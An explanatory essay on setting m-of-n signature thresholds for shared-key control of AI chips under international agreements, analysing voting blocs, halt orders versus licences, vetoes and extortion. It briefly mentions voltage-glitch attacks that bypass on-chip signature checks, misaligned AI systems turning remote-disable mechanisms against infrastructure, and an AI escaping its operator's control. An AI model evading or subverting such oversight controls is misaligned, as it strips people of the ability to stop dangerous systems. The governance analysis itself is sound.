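# Choosing m-of-n thresholds when key-holding states form voting blocs

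## How a shared key scheme works and how blocs change it

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run together in large data centres. A few firms design and make nearly all of those chips, so governments that wanted to limit AI development by treaty could try to enforce the limits through the hardware itself. Such an enforcement system could license, limit or disable AI chips and data centres under an international agreement. States that distrust each other will be reluctant to let any one state decide which data centres to shut down, and they may trust a new international agency no better. In a shared key scheme, each participating state holds a cryptographic key, and the hardware carries out an instruction only when enough states have signed it.

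An m-of-n threshold requires at least m of n keys to sign before an action can happen. With fifteen key-holding states, m = 3 lets any three governments use the system, while m = 15 gives each government a veto. States often decide together because they are allies, depend on a larger neighbour, or are under pressure. A group that signs or refuses together is a voting bloc. Even a threshold near the middle, which may look balanced across fifteen separate governments, can let one bloc control the system or block its use.

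*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and the technical mechanisms used to do so. The survey covers only the mechanisms and leaves aside legal and sovereignty frictions. An m-of-n threshold belongs to both the institution and the mechanisms, because it is the institution's voting rule but is built into the chip. Once enough signatures are counted, the result follows without review by a court or assembly.

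By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No agreement among any states creates shared keys to AI hardware, and the analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation between the United States and China was unlikely any time soon.

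### What the chip checks

The scheme uses digital signatures. Each state generates a pair of numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The state uses its private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

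Suppose the manufacturer has stored all n public keys in the chip, in memory that nobody can rewrite. An instruction then goes through these steps:

1. The chip produces a fresh random number and sends it out.
2. The states draft an instruction that contains this number, the action and the hardware it applies to.
3. Each state that agrees signs the instruction with its private key.
4. The chip checks every signature against the stored public keys, throws out the invalid ones and counts each state once.
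5. If the count reaches m, the chip carries out the instruction. Otherwise it carries on as before.

The random number stops anyone from replaying last year's halt order today.

The circuitry for checking signatures takes up little of a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a circuit design by the engineer James Petrie that checks a signature with about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand copies, spread across the chip so that an attacker cannot simply cut one out, would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors. The same circuit could check eight signatures by running eight times.

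A more compact method, the threshold signature, builds on Adi Shamir's 1979 secret sharing, which splits a secret into n shares so that any m of them recover it and m − 1 reveal nothing. A threshold signature lets m holders of such shares produce one ordinary signature without ever putting the secret back together. The chip then stores one public key and checks one signature. In the usual versions, however, the signature does not show which states signed, which matters for any rule that treats some keys differently from others.

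The most developed hardware proposal is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). It adds an auxiliary processor that monitors the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who would set the chip's rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. In *Part II*, the project's technical volume, Petrie and Aarne (2025) require the design to let the rules change if and only if enough stakeholders named in advance authorize the change. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and an update could also change the conditions for accepting later ones.

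A threshold works only if the hardware enforcing it resists tampering. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on signed firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) in which the attacker jolts the voltage at the instant the chip checks the signature, so that an unsigned program passes. A state that can do this to its own chips can bypass the threshold on them, whatever the value of m. The enclosure should therefore be able to disable the chip permanently before an intruder gets through. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. Retrofitted parts and firmware changes would be ready sooner but would protect less.

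Ansari is more sceptical about the shared part of the scheme than about the circuits, and gives shared cryptographic control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility grades, "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype or settled how states would manage the keys, who would choose the signatories, or what the system should do when a signatory fails to answer. Ansari finds much the same for remote disablement, where people have proposed spreading the authority over several jurisdictions but no one has worked out the design in detail.

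### Shared control of the start switch

The idea of requiring several parties' signatures to use AI hardware predates flexHEG's 2025 volumes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sketched it for large training runs, but called it speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Several parties, or one third party acting for them, would control whether a run could start. Digital votes and vetoes would settle who may use large amounts of computing power and for what. In the technical version, the chips would begin a workload only after all parties had signed it.

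In the notation above, requiring every member's consent means m = n, so any one member can prevent a run by refusing.

Sastry and colleagues cite the precedent of permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that several authorized people must open together. The precedent supports the engineering better than the politics, because the people who unlock a warhead serve one government under one chain of command. If one of them refuses, that signals a mistake or a rogue order. A state's refusal to sign may just be its policy, and it may last for years.

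Sastry and colleagues note that a shared key scheme makes it harder for a lone actor to do enormous harm to everyone else, but also gives great power to each party that can refuse. They recall well-meant veto rights that ended up blocking progress towards the goals they were meant to protect. When m = n, the protection always comes with this veto power. A lower m gives up some of the protection to reduce the veto power, so the choice of m deserves more attention than a technical parameter usually gets.

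They also raise a problem of information. A party cannot vote sensibly on a training run that it knows nothing about, yet the details may be commercial or military secrets. As one remedy, they suggest studying zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Until such proofs work for training runs, a state with no AI laboratory of its own will probably rely on an ally's interpretation of the evidence, and a bloc could form this way without anybody applying pressure.

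*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives one reason states would want keys. A country that is strong militarily today but falling behind in AI may feel pressed to use its strength while it still has it. If AI chips need its signature before their rules can change, it has a lasting say over AI and less reason to strike early. States able to make their own chips could still leave the scheme by producing new ones without the signature check, but old chips would take years to replace and the other states would see it coming. This reasoning holds only if a key gives its holder a say, which depends on m and on the blocs, as the example further down shows.

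### What the keys could authorize

"Control of the enforcement system" covers at least five actions. A halt order stops specified AI hardware or training. A restart lets halted hardware run again. A rule change alters the limits the chips enforce, such as the largest training run they allow. A system shutdown switches off the enforcement system itself, so the AI hardware runs without enforced limits. A transfer of command moves the keys to new holders or gives the system to another body.

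Each can go wrong in two ways, which have names in distributed computing (the study of many machines working as one). A safety failure is an action that gets enough signatures but should not happen. This sense of "safety" is unrelated to AI safety, so a halt order can be a safety failure. A liveness failure is an action that should happen but cannot get enough signatures.

| Action | Safety failure | Liveness failure |
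|---|---|---|
| Halt order | A bloc stops a rival's data centres although they pose no danger | A dangerous training run continues because too few states sign |
| Restart | Hardware comes back on before anyone has dealt with the danger | Harmless hardware stays off long after the danger has passed |
| Rule change | A coalition exempts its own data centres, or loosens a limit that was doing its job | An obsolete limit stays in force |
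| System shutdown | Policing ends while dangerous hardware is still in place | A hacked or captured system goes on disabling hardware |
| Transfer of command | A faction or a thief gains control of the keys | A state that has lost its key, or its government, keeps its seat |

The liveness failure for rule changes may become more serious over time, though it looks like the mildest entry in the table. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power behind frontier models has doubled roughly every six months. If that pace held and the states set a limit level with the frontier, two years of deadlock would leave the limit at a sixteenth of the frontier. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even misaligned AI systems, could turn a remote-disable mechanism against the computing infrastructure it is meant to police, so someone must be able to shut the system down.

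Rule changes and transfers of command affect more than the other actions do. An update can rewrite the conditions for later updates, so a coalition with enough keys to change the rules could lower the threshold for every other action, unless the design forbids it.

The vocabulary borrowed from distributed systems fits imperfectly in one respect, because the key-holding states have no equivalent of the specification that tells a database engineer whether an action should have happened. One bloc can regard a halt as a narrow escape while the bloc whose data centres were shut down regards it as sabotage, and each will treat the event as evidence for a different m.

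### What happens when too few states sign

A threshold needs a default outcome, a rule that determines whether the hardware keeps running or stops when there are too few signatures.

Under a halt-order scheme, the hardware keeps running unless m states sign an order to stop it. Under a licence scheme, it stops or slows down unless m states sign a renewal. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that carry a signed digital certificate, which a regulator renews periodically. The chips stop or slow down if the certificate expires. In Petrie's circuit, as Ansari describes it, each computation uses up part of an allowance, and the circuit halts the logic it guards when the allowance reaches zero. In another design in Ansari's survey, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance.

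Let k be the number of signatures a renewal needs. If r of the n states refuse, n − r can still sign, and the renewal fails if n − r is less than k. So n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips. With fifteen keys and k = 12, that takes four refusals.

A halt order with m = 4 would give those four states the same power. In general, a licence with threshold k and a halt order with threshold n − k + 1 let the same groups of states stop the hardware, so in theory there is no reason to prefer one over the other.

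Halt orders and licences have different effects when a government doesn't respond, whether because it is slow, divided at home or cut off by a cyberattack. Its silence helps keep the chips running under halt orders, but helps stop them under licences. If a licence needs 12 of 15 signatures (k = 12), an attacker who jams four signing offices can shut down every chip. If a halt order needs four signatures (m = 4), an attacker would have to silence twelve of the fifteen states to protect a dangerous training run. The answer to Ansari's unanswered question about unresponsive signatories therefore depends on which of these attacks the designers fear more.

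Licences have one clear advantage over halt orders, which is that they expire even if no message reaches the chip. An owner who expects a halt order can disconnect the data centre from outside networks and keep running it. Shorter licences reduce the delay in stopping a dangerous run but require more frequent signing. A thirty-day licence lets the run continue for up to thirty days after the states refuse to renew it, while a one-day licence requires 365 successful rounds of signing a year.

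The default outcome also changes how a failure is classified. An unwarranted shutdown of harmless data centres is a safety failure if a halt order caused it, but a liveness failure if a renewal received too few signatures, even though the damage is the same. Advice to "put safety before liveness" therefore cannot be applied without knowing whether the hardware keeps running or shuts down when nobody signs.

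### The condition on m

Suppose one bloc holds b of the n keys and its members always sign or refuse together.

The bloc can act alone if its b keys reach the threshold m, so m must be larger than b to prevent this.

A bloc that holds b of the n keys can block an action alone if the remaining n − b keys fall short of the threshold m. To prevent this, m must be no larger than n − b. The smallest number of refusals that stops an action, called the blocking minority, is n − m + 1. Requiring it to exceed b gives the same limit.

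Put together:

b < m ≤ n − b

If n − 2b is positive, exactly n − 2b thresholds satisfy this condition. With fifteen keys, nine thresholds (4 to 12) work if the largest bloc holds three keys, five work if it holds five, three work if it holds six, and only m = 8 works if it holds seven. Only the largest bloc needs testing, because any threshold that restrains it also restrains the smaller ones.

Once a bloc holds half the keys, every threshold lets it act alone, block the others, or both. If it has eight of sixteen keys, m would have to be larger than 8 to stop it from acting alone and no larger than 8 to stop it from blocking. If it has eight of fifteen, the designers can choose which power to give it. The bloc can act alone but not block at m = 7 or below, and it can block but not act alone at m = 9 or above. At m = 8 it can do both, so the other seven keys have no effect on the outcome.

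The same condition applies to licences, with k in place of m. Here, acting alone means keeping the chips running against everyone else's wishes, and blocking alone means stopping the chips.

### Fifteen states in three blocs

In this example, fifteen key-holding states form blocs of 7, 5 and 3, and the members of each bloc vote together. The table shows which blocs can approve an action at each threshold and which can block it.

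| Threshold m | Refusals that block (16 − m) | Who can act | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 15–13 | Any bloc alone | Only all three together |
| 4–5 | 12–11 | The bloc of 7 alone, or the bloc of 5 alone | The blocs of 7 and 5 together |
| 6–7 | 10–9 | The bloc of 7 alone, or the blocs of 5 and 3 together | The bloc of 7 with either other |
| 8 | 8 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| 9–10 | 7–6 | The bloc of 7 with either other | The bloc of 7 alone, or the blocs of 5 and 3 together |
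| 11–12 | 5–4 | The blocs of 7 and 5 together | The bloc of 7 alone, or the bloc of 5 alone |
| 13–15 | 3–1 | Only all three together | Any bloc alone |

Only m = 8 meets the condition, because the bloc of 7 can act alone at any lower threshold and block action alone at any higher one.

The fifteen possible thresholds produce only seven different rules. Diplomats could spend a year negotiating whether m should be 9 or 10 without changing anything, then concede a move from 10 to 11 that takes away all the influence of the bloc of 3. At 11 and 12, the two larger blocs need each other but not the third. At 4 and 5, either larger bloc can act alone. In both cases, the three states in the smallest bloc would hold working keys and their signatures would be valid, but they could not affect the result, so the keys would not give them the lasting say they were supposed to.

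The last column is the third column in reverse order, because it takes m signatures to act and 16 − m refusals to block. Any threshold that makes action easy and obstruction easy to overcome therefore also makes unilateral action easy. A state that fears a rival's halt orders will want a threshold near the bottom of the table, and one that fears a rival's obstruction will want one near the top. Two states that fear the same bloc for these different reasons will disagree about the threshold.

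A threshold of m = 8 meets the condition, but the condition is weak. It prevents any single bloc from deciding alone, but doesn't protect a bloc from the other two acting together. The blocs of 5 and 3 can halt the data centres of the bloc of 7, which may well have most of the data centres, and the bloc of 7 might never join on those terms. One response is to give some keys more weight than others.

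The rule is also fragile if a bloc stops responding. Suppose the bloc of 3 does so because of a war or a dispute over its membership fees. Twelve keys remain, and reaching eight signatures now requires both of the larger blocs. Each of them has therefore gained a veto, without a vote, under a rule that used to let any two blocs act.

New members can also upset a chosen threshold. If two more states receive keys and side with the bloc of 7, the bloc will hold 9 of 17 keys. That is more than half, so no value of m will restrain it. Who gets a key therefore matters as much as the threshold, and a bloc that expects to lose the argument over m has a strong reason to reopen the argument over membership.

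Then there is the matter of margin. At m = 8 the bloc of 7 is one signature short of acting alone and one refusal short of blocking alone. It has only to buy, frighten or persuade a single state in another bloc, or steal one key if it only wants to act. To leave room for d such keys, the designers would have to treat the bloc as if it held b + d, so that the condition becomes:

b + d < m ≤ n − b − d

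With fifteen keys, this has a solution only if b + d is at most 7. The largest bloc can therefore start with at most six keys if the scheme must survive losing one key to it, and at most five if the scheme must survive losing two. Three blocs of five would meet both limits, again with m = 8.

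## The case for letting a minority of states stop the system

The main argument for a low threshold on halt orders is that states can usually repair the damage from a mistaken halt but may be unable to repair the damage from a missed one. A data centre halted by mistake can start again the next day, though its owner loses money, time and perhaps some customers. If a halt order falls one signature short and a dangerous training run continues, the result may be an AI system that nobody can recall. The rule should therefore make missed halts rare, even if that means more mistaken ones.

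A missed halt may be final, partly because software is easy to copy. Onni Aarne and James Petrie note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out of the monitored hardware. A later halt order would stop the monitored chips but would not affect the copy.

Governments also lack a good substitute for a halt order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines what US officials could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity fast enough. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even a court order might fail, because backup generators and batteries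 could keep a data centre running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. A shared key scheme bypasses the courts and the power company, but only if enough states sign.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone AI systems far more capable than humans until proper safeguards are in place, potentially for decades. It also raises the question of how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%. The AI developer Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. Neither position settles how few states should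 be able to impose a pause, but supporters of a low threshold would argue that the option is worth little if the states running the most dangerous projects have to agree to use it.

Whether states can undo a mistaken halt depends on who may undo it. Suppose any five of fifteen keys can halt a data centre and any eight can restart it. If five states object to the data centre, the other ten can restart it, but the five can then halt it again. A minority that can repeat its order has a permanent veto over the hardware, as if the chips ran on a licence that needed eleven signatures. The treaty could limit repeat orders, say to one thirty-day halt a year, but then the operator of a dangerous run could wait out the thirty days. The argument from irreversibility is strongest for short halts, because a developer that loses a year while its rivals keep working doesn't get the year back.

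### An off-switch at 30 percent

Even without a treaty, some states may be able to stop a rival's AI project by attacking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, extends this idea by giving many states the power to stop a project.

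Under the strategy, a new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and coordinate AI development there. Its executive would resemble the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which began running a common market in coal and steel for six European countries in the early 1950s. The Community's Council of Ministers could constrain the High Authority on important decisions. Similarly, "a sufficiently large minority" of member states could vote to impose a pause on AI progress against the new organization's wishes.

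Under the proposal, member states would also share a remote off-switch for computing infrastructure. The suggested threshold for using it is about 30% of them, though it could be higher, possibly even above 50%. The low threshold is meant to stop a coalition from shielding a dangerous project, whether its members collude or just decline to act. With fifteen keys, 30% means five signatures, so eleven states would have to refuse to block a halt order. If twelve signatures were required, four refusals would block it.

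A key to the off-switch also gives some power to states that have no other way to intervene. A great power that fears a rival's data centre can hack or bomb it, but a small state facing the same danger from an out-of-control AI system can do neither. The strategy keeps military strikes as a last resort, and would put data centres in remote places so that an attack would harm few people. A halt order is still much better than a strike because it leaves the data centre intact, and a great power that can find four partners to sign the order with it has less reason to attack.

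The author thinks 30% is high enough to prevent abuse by any single state or handful of states. The argument also relies on dividing power between the organization and its members. Each can intervene without the other, so capturing one doesn't disable enforcement. This protects against failures to halt the hardware when necessary, but not against mistaken halts, since every additional party that can stop the hardware on its own can also do so wrongly.

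### Thirty percent of fifteen states

The claim about a handful of states fails in the earlier example of fifteen states in blocs of 7, 5 and 3. With a threshold of five signatures, either of the larger blocs can stop the hardware alone and the bloc of 3 has no influence, even though the rule was supposed to empower small states. The bloc of 3 would gain influence at a threshold of six, because the bloc of 5 would then need its help. It would also gain influence at a threshold of three, but any bloc could then stop the hardware alone.

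Adding members doesn't solve this. Whether there are fifteen states or 150, if they divide into three blocs, the largest must hold at least a third of the keys, which is more than 30%. A 30% threshold can restrain every bloc only if there are at least four blocs, each with less than 30% of the keys. With fifteen keys, this means that no bloc can hold more than four.

Raising the figure above 50%, as the author allows, would give m = 8 in the example. But a minority could no longer stop the system, and any two blocs could shield a project by both refusing. The range from 30% to just over 50% therefore covers two quite different systems, and the argument against shielding supports only the lower end.

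A supporter could accept that either large bloc can halt the other, and argue that each would hesitate to do so because the other could reply in kind. This deterrence works when both blocs have a lot to lose. If the bloc of 7 has most of the data centres and the bloc of 5 has few, a mutual halt would hurt the bloc of 7 far more, and the bloc of 5 may find that attractive.

Aarne and Petrie write that states might combine against another member over a political dispute, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Their example is a coalition that changes the rules to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state. Halt orders make it easier to target a state, because the coalition can name the data centres. Requiring every halt to apply to everyone would help somewhat, but a rule against one kind of chip can formally apply to everyone and still hurt only one country. Aarne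 and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules.

The treaty could list legitimate grounds for a halt, but the chip can check only signatures, not reasons. Lawmakers face a similar difficulty within a single country. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would trigger the AI kill switches they want, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified.

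Aarne and Petrie suggest a safeguard at the opposite extreme, in which a chip could accept an operating licence from any one of several major states. Disabling the chip would then require all of them to refuse, so no bloc could cripple a rival that held one of these keys. But each of those states could also keep its own dangerous project running, which the 30% switch was meant to prevent.

### "Embracing veto power"

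If requiring five signatures for a halt is better than requiring eight because fewer halts are missed, requiring only one is better still. Aarne and Petrie reach this threshold through their basic design for updating the rules on chips. A small group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign each update to the chips' firmware. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip with expired firmware locks down. Every owner must therefore install the latest rules, and one approver could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign the next update.

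Aarne and Petrie treat each approver's veto mainly as a defect, and add a way for some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, to extend the current rules during a disagreement. But under the heading "Embracing Veto Power", they also consider leaving the veto in place, so that AI development could continue only with the consent of every major stakeholder. They say this could be seen as justified because the consequences would be global and might threaten humanity's existence. This is equivalent to setting m = 1 for halt orders, since any one approver could stop development.

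Under unanimity, an extension gives the last word to the approver most tolerant of risk, since it can refuse any stricter rule while the old one stays in force. Removing the extension shifts that power to the most cautious approver, because the chips stop if it won't sign. A state that believes advanced AI could kill everyone will want the expiry date to have this effect. Other states will notice that an approver could also refuse to sign in order to get something it wants.

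### Extortion by threatened shutdown

An approver could demand almost anything in return for its signature, such as chips, money or an end to sanctions. Aarne and Petrie are most worried about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign the next update, which would disable only the hardware of states that had kept to the agreement, while it kept running its own.

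The power to extend old rules reduces this danger but can let an approver cheat. Suppose there are three approvers and any one of them can extend the current rules. No single approver can make demands of the others by threatening a shutdown, but each can publicly agree to a stricter update, secretly extend the old rules, and use them in some of its own data centres. Requiring all three signatures for an extension stops an approver from cheating this way alone, but lets any one of them shut everything down. If an extension needs two signatures, any pair can make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a secure processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions. That would make it safer to let one approver extend the rules, though how such a processor would work is still a research question.

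Some of this leverage may be welcome. Aarne and Petrie mention that a group of approvers could use it to secure a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or a higher standard of safety. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, defends such pressure when its purpose is to overcome barriers to mutual benefit rather than to extract concessions. The distinction is reasonable, but a threshold cannot enforce it. A state can withhold its signature to get free chips just as it can to get better safety tests, and a state that wants chips can easily describe its demand as one about safety.

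The limit on extortion is the point at which the victim would rather leave. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of two rival powers that can keep an agreement or break it and race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power. Winning the race is worth w, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the power that breaks the agreement first will win if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement pays only if

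w(1 − p)q > 1

With w = 1.5 and p = 0.1, values that Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, q has to be above about 0.74. This means a power would leave only if it had almost three-to-one odds of winning.

Setting the right-hand side to 1 assumes that the agreement preserves the existing balance of power. The agreement is worth less than that, say c, to a power that keeps making concessions to avoid a shutdown. That power does better by breaking the agreement when w(1 − p)q exceeds c. Even with no head start (q = 0.5), w(1 − p)q is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675. On these numbers, a victim of extortion does better by breaking the agreement once it has lost about a third of the agreement's value.

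A power that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in three would tolerate losing half the agreement's value. With p back at 0.1, a power that values victory twice as much as the agreement would leave after losing a tenth. The model is crude, as its authors say, and it leaves out the years that a state may need to build chips without the signature check. But it points to a crux in the argument for minority vetoes, which is how the leading powers view a race. Vetoes are easiest to sustain when those powers already fear a race and most likely to break up the agreement when they are confident of winning one.

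### What keeps running after a stop

The damage a veto can do depends on what still works after the signatures expire, and in the basic design nothing does. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips could instead fall back on a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of permissions that no later vote can remove. They compare it to a bill of rights.

The baseline could allow any computation on a small cluster of chips with a slow connection to the outside. Its designers could cap the cluster at roughly the size a malicious group could assemble anyway from consumer hardware, so the permission would add little danger. The baseline could also allow some larger workloads, such as running models that the proper authorities had already approved as safe, whatever happened to the rules afterwards.

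A generous baseline would weaken the extortionist's threat, because hospitals and banks could keep using approved models while governments argued. It might even make the extension mechanism unnecessary. A state could also more easily accept having no veto over new rules, since it could reject them and fall back on the baseline.

A related reply is to apply the veto only to chips used to develop new AI. Chips that run existing models, particularly in critical systems, would follow a baseline that prevents their use for research. A minority of states that refused to sign would then delay the next generation of models without switching off the current one, which is close to what supporters of a minority veto want.

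Neither reply is ready to use. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware. They also doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, whatever else they could still run. Any fixed allowance also permits more as software improves. The Multi-Sovereign strategy estimates that better algorithms multiply what a given set of chips can do by roughly ten each year. At that rate, a cluster that was harmless when the states wrote the baseline could do a hundred times as much two years later, and a baseline that nobody can revoke would then protect dangerous work too.

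The line between research and deployment may not hold either. The same author points out that a growing share of AI capability comes from running models for longer, or running more of them, after training. If those models can do AI research themselves, a deployment chip that runs thousands of them is also being used for research. The baseline would have to restrict both the type of computation and what the models work on, and the second is much harder for a chip to check.

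### Stopping the enforcement system itself

The arguments so far for a low threshold apply to halting AI hardware. Shutting down the enforcement system instead frees that hardware from its limits. If five of fifteen keys were enough to shut down the system, a bloc of five states caught training a forbidden model could remove the controls before anyone else's halt order took effect. Irreversibility also favours a high threshold here, because a wrongful shutdown could let through every dangerous run the system had been holding back.

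States need some defence against an enforcement system that has been hacked or captured. The Multi-Sovereign strategy leaves them able to act outside the central organization, even by launching missile strikes on its data centres. With a baseline ruleset, a minority of states could take the less drastic step of suspending the system's power to issue new permissions and orders. The chips would then drop to the baseline as their current permissions expired. A violator would gain nothing, because its large training runs would stop along with everyone else's. But the suspension would also harm the innocent. If the hacked system had been disabling legitimate data centres, suspending it would give their owners back only small clusters and approved models. The rest of their hardware would stay off until a larger group of states agreed on how to bring it back.

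## The case for requiring every major power to agree

The states with the most data centres have the most to lose from a low threshold on halt orders. In the fifteen-state example, a threshold of five would let the bloc of 5 stop the hardware of the bloc of 7 at any time. A government in the larger bloc would be fitting its own chips with an off switch that its rivals could use. If every major power has to sign, no coalition can use the system against one of them without that state's own signature.

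The scheme needs the major powers because it controls only the chips that contain the signature check. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written in late 2025, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A better voting rule would achieve little if it kept the United States or China out, so supporters of unanimity see the veto as necessary for having a scheme at all.

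Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the flexHEG volume on international security, supply the model of a two-power race that gave the limit on extortion. It can also put a rough figure on this price. As before, an agreement is worth 1 and racing is worth w(1 − p)q, the value of winning times the chances of avoiding catastrophe and of coming first. Now suppose there is no veto, and let a be the chance that the other members use the system against a power that joins and leave it with nothing. Joining is then worth 1 − a, and it pays only if

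1 − a > w(1 − p)q

With w = 1.5 and p = 0.1, a power that expects an even race (q = 0.5) will join as long as a is below about 0.33. A leader that gives itself a 70% chance of winning will stay out if a is above 0.055. So the leader, the state that matters most to the scheme, will accept the least risk of being outvoted.

A veto removes that risk but adds a chance s that deadlock lets a catastrophe happen. The agreement is then worth 1 − s, so a veto helps persuade a power to join only if that power thinks s is smaller than a. Whether a power would join without a veto also depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. If the same leader puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at one in three, it will join without a veto as long as a is below 0.3. The claim that great powers will never join without a veto is therefore strongest when they are not very afraid of AI.

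### Named approvers and counted votes

In an appendix on how chips could accept new rules, Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of authorizing a change. In the approver design, major states or groups of states hold a small number of keys, and every key holder must approve a change, which amounts to an m-of-n threshold with m = n. Because this makes changes hard to pass, they expect any change that does pass to reflect real international agreement about a risk rather than one group's political aims.

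The alternative is to pass a rule with k of n votes. States could hold different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. A state could also divide its votes among several representatives who were free to disagree. Aarne and Petrie doubt this would last, because governments would have good reason to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

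They mistakenly write that a major state needs at least n − k votes to block a new rule by itself. It needs at least n − k + 1, because n − k refusals still leave the k votes required to pass the rule.

Their argument still holds after the correction. A major state with too few votes to block a decision alone has to worry that the others will combine against it, so it will bargain for more. Suppose there are 100 votes and k = 67. Blocking takes 34 votes, so at most two states can have a veto. For five states to have one, k must be at least 81, and at 81 the five would hold every vote. At k = 85 each of them needs 16 votes for a veto, which leaves 20 for everyone else, and the five need five of those 20 to pass anything. Bargaining among major powers therefore pushes a voting system towards the approver design, perhaps with a small role left for other states. This is why Aarne and Petrie concentrate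 on approvers.

Being a named approver is also safer than having enough votes to block. At m = 13 in the example of fifteen states, the bloc of 3 can veto any decision, but only if all three members refuse, so it loses its veto if a rival wins over one of them. A named approver can veto a decision without its allies, and it keeps that power however many new members the scheme admits.

Aarne and Petrie also give the case against. It could be useful for a large majority to be able to overrule one state, for example if that state were gaining too much power through AI. States might agree to such a rule if they were unsure enough which of them it would be used against. The United States and China must be fairly sure it could be used against them, since they lead in AI and have the data centres most worth stopping.

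Instead of giving each power a veto, chips could be permanently built to reject any rule update designed to disadvantage a particular state. A power with that guarantee could tolerate being outvoted. But someone would have to define "disadvantage" precisely enough for a chip to check, and Aarne and Petrie do not know how to do that.

### One licence is enough

The strictest proposed protection is an operating licence that any one of several major states can issue. A chip needs only one licence to run (k = 1), so stopping it requires all n issuing states to refuse, or all five if n = 5.

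Under the approver design, a rule change needs every signature, while a licence needs only one. Both requirements give a major state the same protection, because nobody can impose a new rule on its chips or switch them off without its consent. The thresholds differ because signing an update changes what the chip does, while signing a licence lets it keep running as it is.

Under the single-licence rule, chips could keep running even if a war or cyberattack disabled four of the five signing offices. But one stolen key would be enough to license any chip in the world.

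Requiring every major power to agree to a halt also lets each one protect more than its own hardware. Each can license the chips of its allies and customers, so a halt would in practice reach only the states and companies that none of the five wanted to defend. That may be enough to deal with a criminal group, but it would do little about a dangerous project in a country friendly to one of the five.

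The single-licence rule interferes with another use Aarne and Petrie have in mind for licences. A government might report some of its chips as lost while running them in a secret data centre. Other states could regain some confidence if they knew the missing chips had no valid licence, but under this rule the government that hid the chips could also license them. The designers could make an exception for chips that nobody can locate, but that exception would need its own threshold.

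### A council of two

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) requires unanimity within the smallest possible group. It relies on inspectors and monitored data centres rather than shared keys, but one could write most of its decision rules as thresholds.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and the budget, and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would track chips and update the technical limits. All "proactive" Council decisions require consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties may recommend amendments, but amendments take effect only when the Council agrees on them. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from 2026, describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of these two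 states.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can prevent such a run from starting anywhere in the coalition.

A single refusal keeps a run from starting, but it could also cancel a pause on a run already under way. The technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. Read literally, though, the veto over its decisions would let China cancel a pause on a Chinese run and the United States cancel one on an American run.

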